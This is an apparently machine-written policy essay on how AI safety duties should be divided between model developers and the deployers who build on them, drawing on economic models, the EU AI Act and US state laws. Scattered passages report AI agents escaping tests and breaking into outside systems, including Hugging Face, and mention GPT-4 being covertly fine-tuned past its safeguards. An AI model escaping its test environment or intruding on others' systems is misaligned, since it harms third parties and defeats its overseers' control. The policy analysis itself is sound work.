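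Suppose the rule of 1.8 applies to products that bring in half of the developer's revenue. The developer would then do best by supplying 0.5 instead of 1. Regulated products would fall from 2 to 1.8 and all the others from 2 to 1.5, so the rule would hurt even customers it didn't cover. But if regulated products brought in less than 40 per cent of the revenue, the developer would keep supplying 1. A rule for medical note-taking alone is therefore unlikely to make a large developer's main model less safe. The developer might still do less for medical customers, for example by testing fewer clinical tasks.

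The same calculation applies if the rule covers everyone but only half of the deployers obey it. The average product would end at 1.65, which is worse than the 1.8 under full compliance. Laufer and colleagues assume that deployers either comply or leave the market, so they may understate the damage from a badly enforced rule.

Competition between developers would probably reduce the effect. Under the rule of 1.8, the deployer earns 0.36 with a developer that supplies nothing but would earn 3 with a rival that supplied 1, so it would switch if the rival's model were otherwise as good. Laufer and colleagues' formal results cover one developer and one deployer, and they leave competition to later research.

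### Liability, reputation and outsiders

The profit formulas don't include lawsuits or a separate concern for reputation. Whether either would stop a developer from withdrawing depends on what triggers the loss. In the example, the developer gains 0.6 by withdrawing. If it expected to lose more than that in court for supplying less than 1, it would continue to supply 1. But if it lost money only when the finished product was unsafe, the loss would work much like lower revenue. The developer would want a safer product but would still let the deployer pay for it.

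In the model, firms invest in safety because a safer product earns more. That is plausible for preventing a missed allergy, which might lose the software firm a customer, but less plausible for a safeguard that protects a distant hospital from a cyberattack. If that safeguard earned nothing extra, neither firm in the model would provide it, so a rule for deployers couldn't reduce it.

Developers do provide some safeguards of this kind, such as classifiers for biological weapons, so they must have other motives. If they mainly fear blame, a law that made deployers legally responsible might weaken that motive. If they fear the catastrophe itself, such a law would make little difference. The model can't show which motive they have.

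### A related model of openness

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, exempt open-source models from certain duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how such exemptions affect a developer and a deployer. The developer starts with a model of a given performance and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The deployer then improves it. A regulator sets the level of openness at which a model counts as open-source, and a developer whose model falls below that level pays a penalty.

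A developer that opens its model loses some revenue and has to do the work of releasing it, but it improves its reputation and moves some of the cost of running the model to the deployer. The deployer can improve an open model more cheaply than a closed one, so a rule that makes the developer open its model can lead the deployer to do more to improve it.

In one example, the model is weak, with a performance of 0.1, and the firms bargain over the revenue. Without a rule, the developer keeps the model almost completely closed, and the deployer barely improves it. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and performance reaches 0.27. The developer's profit rises from 0.048 to 0.058, and the deployer's from 0.048 to 0.109. For a strong model, opening mostly moves profit from the developer to the deployer. If the threshold is too high relative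 to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and both firms earn less.

Qiu and colleagues also give a formula for the lowest penalty that persuades a developer to open its model:

p = θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

Here θ is the threshold, α0 and α1 are performance before and after the deployer's work, ε is the reputational gain, and c is the cost of running the model. The formula overstates the penalty needed because it uses the same final performance for the closed and open versions. In the example above, it gives a penalty of at least 0.11, but a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make the developer open its model.

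In one model, the deployer's extra work under a weak safety rule lets the developer do less, while in the other, the developer's concession under the openness rule makes the deployer's work cheaper. Publishing test results and known faults is probably more like the second case, since it would help the note-taking firm test its own software without doing the work for it. But Qiu and colleagues measure performance, not safety, and acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the risks of more capable models.

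Their predictions broadly match how companies release models, since the strongest models tend to be more closed. The comparison isn't very precise, because their data list Gemma 2 as closed although Google published its weights. It also doesn't show how companies respond to a rule.

### What evidence from real firms would look like

To detect backfiring in practice, researchers would need to measure the developer's contribution to safety separately from the deployer's. They could do this by running the paired test of the plain API and the finished product, with the same requests, before and after a country introduced a minimum standard for deployers.

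If the rule backfired, the plain API would do worse on the harms the standard covers, deployers' safeguards would prevent more of those harms, and finished products would be less safe than before, with many only just meeting the standard. If the first two changes happened but finished products became safer, the developer would have shifted work to deployers, but the rule would not have backfired. The theory would look doubtful if a developer didn't reduce its effort when a standard slightly below existing safety levels covered most of its revenue.

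Developers replace their models every few months, and newer ones are often safer for unrelated reasons. A developer could therefore cut its safety work while its API still became safer. Researchers would have to estimate how much safer the API would have become without the rule, perhaps by comparing regulated uses with similar unregulated ones. They could also look at what a developer can change for one group of customers, such as default filters, documentation and technical support. Internal budgets would be more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

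No study of this kind seems to exist for AI. Laufer and colleagues call it "prohibitive" to assess each regulatory approach empirically, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that their model does not measure any existing law. OpenAI leaves the filter for everyday content to deployers. This resembles the predicted behaviour, but the filter was already optional in 2024, and nobody has shown that a rule for deployers led OpenAI to make it so.

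An older industry might be easier to study than AI. Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but exempts large suppliers. Researchers could check whether contamination at the suppliers rose after such a law. That would test whether firms respond in this way, though it couldn't show how large the effect would be for AI.

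## Whether passing on protection should be required

The European Union regulates model developers as well as some of the products built on their models, so it avoids the risk that a rule for deployers alone could backfire. American state laws on the strongest models mostly regulate developers. Both the EU and the states have done more about catastrophes than about the everyday errors that worry customers such as clinics.

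### What EU law gives a deployer

The note-taking firm, the deployer in this chain, is a "downstream provider" under the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "deployer" for the clinic, which uses the finished software in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that intend to build on them enough information to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, architecture, number of parameters, input formats and licence, and information about its training and testing data. The list doesn't include test results, safeguards or failure rates.

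The Act also requires the developer to record how it tested the model and what it found. This record covers much of what the note-taking firm wants to know, but the developer has to give it only to regulators that ask for it. The firm could argue that a tendency to leave out allergies is a limitation, which the developer has to explain even though the annex doesn't list it. The developer could reply that the details are a trade secret, which Article 53 protects.

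Teichmann (2026) is more optimistic in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. He compares the documentation to a model card, which summarizes a model's performance, known risks and failure modes, and concludes that deployers will get what they need to manage their own risks. The minimum list covers much less than a model card does.

A developer can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that it complies. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documents for regulators and deployers, and another chapter covers safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in some other way. Signing therefore affects how a developer proves compliance more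 than what a deployer receives.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model has "systemic risk". A firm that builds on an exempt model can examine the weights, but it has no right to an explanation of them.

Article 25 goes further, but only for products the Act classes as high-risk. The maker of such a product and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the agreement is meant to let makers comply fully even when they depend on other companies' parts. But the two companies settle the details themselves, which suits a hospital group with lawyers better than a small firm that must accept a developer's standard terms.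 The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish contract templates, but companies don't have to use them.

A stronger duty applies when a business turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. This is the nearest the Act comes to requiring a component safety case. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it might be able to do with a sentence in its terms.

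The note-taking firm can't rely on Article 25 yet, because the EU has pushed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Software that only drafts notes may also fall outside the high-risk class, though software that suggests diagnoses is more likely to fall within it. If the firm's software is high-risk, the clinic will have duties too. Teichmann lists human oversight, keeping the system's logs for at least six months and being open with the people affected, which would give the patient some protection of her own.

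### Systemic risk and the Commission's powers

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition of "systemic risk" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers only dangers that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain.

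These duties mostly protect third parties, such as the distant hospital. A wrong dose in one patient's file is far from a systemic risk. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* describes reports that go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities, so an organisation that a model has broken into may still have to wait for someone to tell it about the break-in.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

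The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered whether deployers were getting their documentation. Early enforcement has therefore benefited the public and copyright holders.

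In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about what it covers, with some arguing that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers' narrower reading prevails, the Act won't protect the next company attacked by a model that escapes a test.

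A deployer can complain to the European Commission if it thinks a developer has broken these rules. The form in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the deployer to identify itself. PPC Land points out that the Commission keeps the file for ten years and that the developer can read it when defending itself. A small deployer may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't replace.

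End users and third parties can't use this route. The Commission's general complaint tool excludes breaches of the rules for model developers, and it covers only certain products, such as those a developer builds on its own model. A doctor with a complaint about the note-taking software would have to go to a national authority.

### American laws and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework describing how it approaches safety standards. A deployer can read about the developer's policies in this framework but can't use it to find out how often the deployer's own product will fail.

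A newer Californian law, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. A state agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and its author, Senator McNerney, said in a California Senate press release that the framework is voluntary. It could eventually help the clinic more than SB 53 does, because an assessor can examine a finished system as well as a model, but careless firms are the least likely to volunteer.

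An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model or application, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The summary of the final law does not include this presumption. It might have led more firms to seek certification, but it would have made it harder for a patient harmed by a certified product to win compensation.

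New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on frontier developers. OpenAI accepted independent assessment under the White House accord of 29 September, but the accord is voluntary, so neither a customer nor a victim can enforce it.

| Measure | Who gains most | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53 | Deployers, who get basic documentation, and copyright holders | End users; deployers that want test results |
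| EU Article 55 | Third parties exposed to large-scale harm | Patients harmed by ordinary errors; victims who need a prompt warning |
| EU Article 25, once it applies | Makers of high-risk products, and indirectly their users | Everyone who uses other products |
| California's SB 53 | Third parties, through public scrutiny of developers | Deployers that need facts about their own product |
| California's SB 813 | Customers of companies that volunteer | Customers of companies that don't |
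| New York's RAISE Act | Third parties exposed to severe harm | Deployers and end users with everyday problems |
| White House accord | The public, if the companies keep their promises | Anyone who needs an enforceable right |

### Filters and checks on toymakers

Requiring a safety measure makes most sense when companies won't take it voluntarily and outsiders can check it. If the requirement leads others to do less safety work, that loss counts against it.

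OpenAI has left its filter for everyday content optional since at least 2024, so developers probably won't turn such filters on by default unless they are required to. A regulator could check compliance in an afternoon by opening an account, changing no settings and sending test requests. The filter already exists, so the main drawback would be more false refusals.

Suppose the filter prevents $5,000 of harm a year in a product that needs it, and causes false refusals that cost $500 a year in a product that doesn't. With these invented figures, turning the filter on by default is worthwhile if more than one in eleven of the deployers that leave the setting alone needed it. That seems likely, but some deployers might treat a general filter as sufficient and do no testing of their own. The developer should therefore have to publish what the filter misses.

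The case for vetting companies that build for children is stronger, because PIRG easily signed up as a toymaker. Regulators could check compliance by trying to sign up the same way.

A ten-hour review at $100 an hour would add 5 cents to the price of each toy in a run of 20,000, but $20 in a run of 50. The rule could allow very small makers a simpler review. The reviewer should ask for test results from the finished toy, because even a careless company can tick a box promising to protect children.

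Some toymakers would avoid the review by lying about their product or by switching to an open-weight model they run themselves. Toys therefore need their own safety standard, whichever model they use. On its own, that standard might lead developers to do less, so lawmakers should adopt it together with the vetting duty.

### Complaints and published counts

Developers already take complaints about their own apps, but they have less reason to want complaints about other firms' products. Such complaints are expensive to read and may show that a developer knew about a fault before somebody got hurt. Few developers would therefore set up a proper way to receive them unless the law required it. A regulator could test the system by sending in complaints and seeing what happens.

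The route would work only if the product named its model. Many complaints would be about the deployer's own software, which the developer couldn't do much about. A reasonable rule would give the deployer the first chance to respond, because deployers might otherwise send every complaint to the developer and stop answering their customers. The rule would also require the deployer to forward reports of serious harm and any pattern of similar errors, and let users go straight to the developer if the deployer ignored them.

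Developers voluntarily publish some figures on enforcement, as OpenAI did with its police referrals, but they choose which ones. A law could make them publish how often they warn or block customers, as the Center for American Progress asked. Counting takes little work for a company that already keeps the records, but outsiders can't verify the totals unless an auditor can sample those records.

A total number of bans could do harm if people used it to rank companies. A developer could ban more innocent users to look strict, or monitor less, and so find less misuse, to look safe. The rule should also require figures for successful appeals and for banned users who came back. Separate figures for the developer's own app and for deployers' products would be especially useful. If OpenAI acted against one account in 10,000 in ChatGPT but one in 100,000 among the users of other firms' products,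 the difference might mean that the other firms' users behave better or that OpenAI can't see them.

### Safety cases

Competition alone seems unlikely to produce component safety cases, because a developer that publishes a failure rate looks worse than a rival that publishes none. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to publish its failure rate.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses a stated allergy in fewer than one draft in 2,000, a tester would need to read about 6,000 drafts of consultations that mention an allergy and find no omissions. At five minutes a draft, that is 500 hours of reading, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. If 200 firms each ran the test, they would spend $10 million between them. The developer could instead run it once, and each firm could then run a smaller test of what it had added.

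The developer would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model, and might forbid medical use instead, which the exception in Article 25 encourages. Deployers might also rely on the developer's figure and skip their own tests. It would therefore be sensible to apply the requirement first to a few common uses where errors can injure people. For other uses, developers could at least disclose known failures and publish the results of tests run without their own added instructions. This would take little effort because they already have the information.

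### Warnings to victims

A developer whose model breaks into somebody's system has reasons to keep quiet about it. A duty to warn the victim would be easy to follow but harder to enforce, because a regulator may not know about an intrusion that nobody has reported.

The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the cases that go undetected. If a developer saves $2 million by staying silent and has a 20 per cent chance of being found out, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make silence the worse choice. The AI Office's anonymous tool for whistleblowers could raise that chance, which would allow a smaller fine. A developer might also respond to the penalty by looking less carefully for intrusions by its own models. To prevent this, the law should require it to keep records of what its agents do during tests, and penalise it for missing intrusions that are obvious from those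 records.

A duty to warn people whom a user has threatened would be more dangerous, because a warning based on a misunderstanding could ruin the user's reputation or provoke him. A duty to report threats to the police under published criteria would be better.

### Access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic offer less restricted models to approved security teams, though no law requires them to. This brings them customers and goodwill, and a law that only required them to have such a scheme would change nothing.

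Requiring developers to give every applicant who claims to be a defender access to the special model would be a mistake, because attackers make the same claim. It would also give developers a reason to weaken or withdraw the model. A narrower rule could require developers to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed time, give reasons for refusals and treat competitors' staff like other applicants. An auditor could check most of this from application records. Requiring developers to answer victims of an attack within hours would cost more, because they would have to pay staff to be on call.

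### Who should carry the duties

The Center for American Progress, which calls for compulsory filters, and PIRG, which objects to unvetted toymakers, both put the main duties on developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A regulator can inspect half a dozen developers every year but could hardly inspect 18,000 of their customers, which supports putting the main duties on developers.

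Williams and colleagues agree that rules for developers will be necessary, but think they may not be enough, because businesses that modify a model can undo its safety training or make it more capable. In one experiment they cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API until it acted on harmful instructions. Most of the techniques in one survey improved a finished model's test scores by more than training it with five times the computing power would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

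Regulating every business that modifies a model would burden thousands of harmless firms. Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a business directly only if its changes are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the rule would meaningfully reduce that risk. A government could instead require developers to limit what customers can change. The main weakness in the case for direct rules is that, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, there are few proven examples of harm from modified models.

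Teichmann also wants duties on both layers. He divides them according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits from the activity and who can prevent harm. For weapons knowledge, most of these tests point to the developer. For a missed allergy, they point to different parties, because the developer controls how the model was trained, the software firm knows what can go wrong in a clinic, and the doctor can catch the mistake. Shared duties make sense here if each party has a definite task. A law that only required all three to take reasonable care would let each blame the others.

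### The objection from open models

A developer can meet many of these duties only if it runs the service. A company that publishes its model's weights can't vet the toymakers who download them or count the users it has blocked. Requiring these duties of every developer would effectively ban open-weight models. But if the law exempted open models completely, companies that disliked the rules could avoid them by switching to open models.

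The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, considers restrictions on open models more dangerous than the models themselves. It argues that open models are cheaper and more adaptable, increase competition and make it harder for a government to control access to information. It cites the investigation at Hugging Face as an example of an open model being useful. It wrongly names Claude as the attacker instead of OpenAI's agents, but the mistake doesn't affect that point.

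Rules can also entrench large firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year would take 10 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 million a year, but 0.01 per cent if it earns $50 billion. California reduces this problem by applying its framework rule only to large frontier developers.

The objection is strong against vetting and monitoring duties for companies that don't run a service, but much weaker against a duty to disclose known failures, which the publisher of an open model can meet as easily as anyone else. Anyone who hosts an open model and sells access to it could vet and monitor the customers. Nobody could do this for a copy that a company runs privately, so the finished product would need its own rule.

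### National rules and the charge of self-interest

Some developers favour national rules in the United States. Anthropic, for example, wants a statutory power to block unsafe models. A single law would spare developers from preparing different documents for California and New York, and would cover people in states that have passed no laws of their own. But a national law that replaced stricter state laws would reduce protection for people in those states. Waiting for a national law could also delay protection. McNerney defended SB 813 on the grounds that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to lead on assessing AI's risks.

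Critics suspect that developers want rules that hurt their competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Those models undercut both companies on price. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, describes the timing of the calls for a slowdown as "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

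Neither critic thinks the companies are simply lying. Von Thun says that many of their views on safety are genuinely held, and Loke believes they have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire who does not sell a model, also thinks the harm from public models with their refusals removed outweighs the benefits.

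The conflict of interest is therefore a better argument about who should write the rules than about whether to have any. Von Thun points to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk because people outside the industry helped decide them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged that companies' talk of extinction might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

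One way to judge a developer's sincerity is by how much the rules it supports would hurt its business. Limits on Chinese chips cost OpenAI little and may protect its sales. A duty to publish failure rates, take complaints about its customers' products or warn the victims of its own tests would cost it money and expose it to lawsuits, so supporting those rules would be much better evidence that it wants to protect others.
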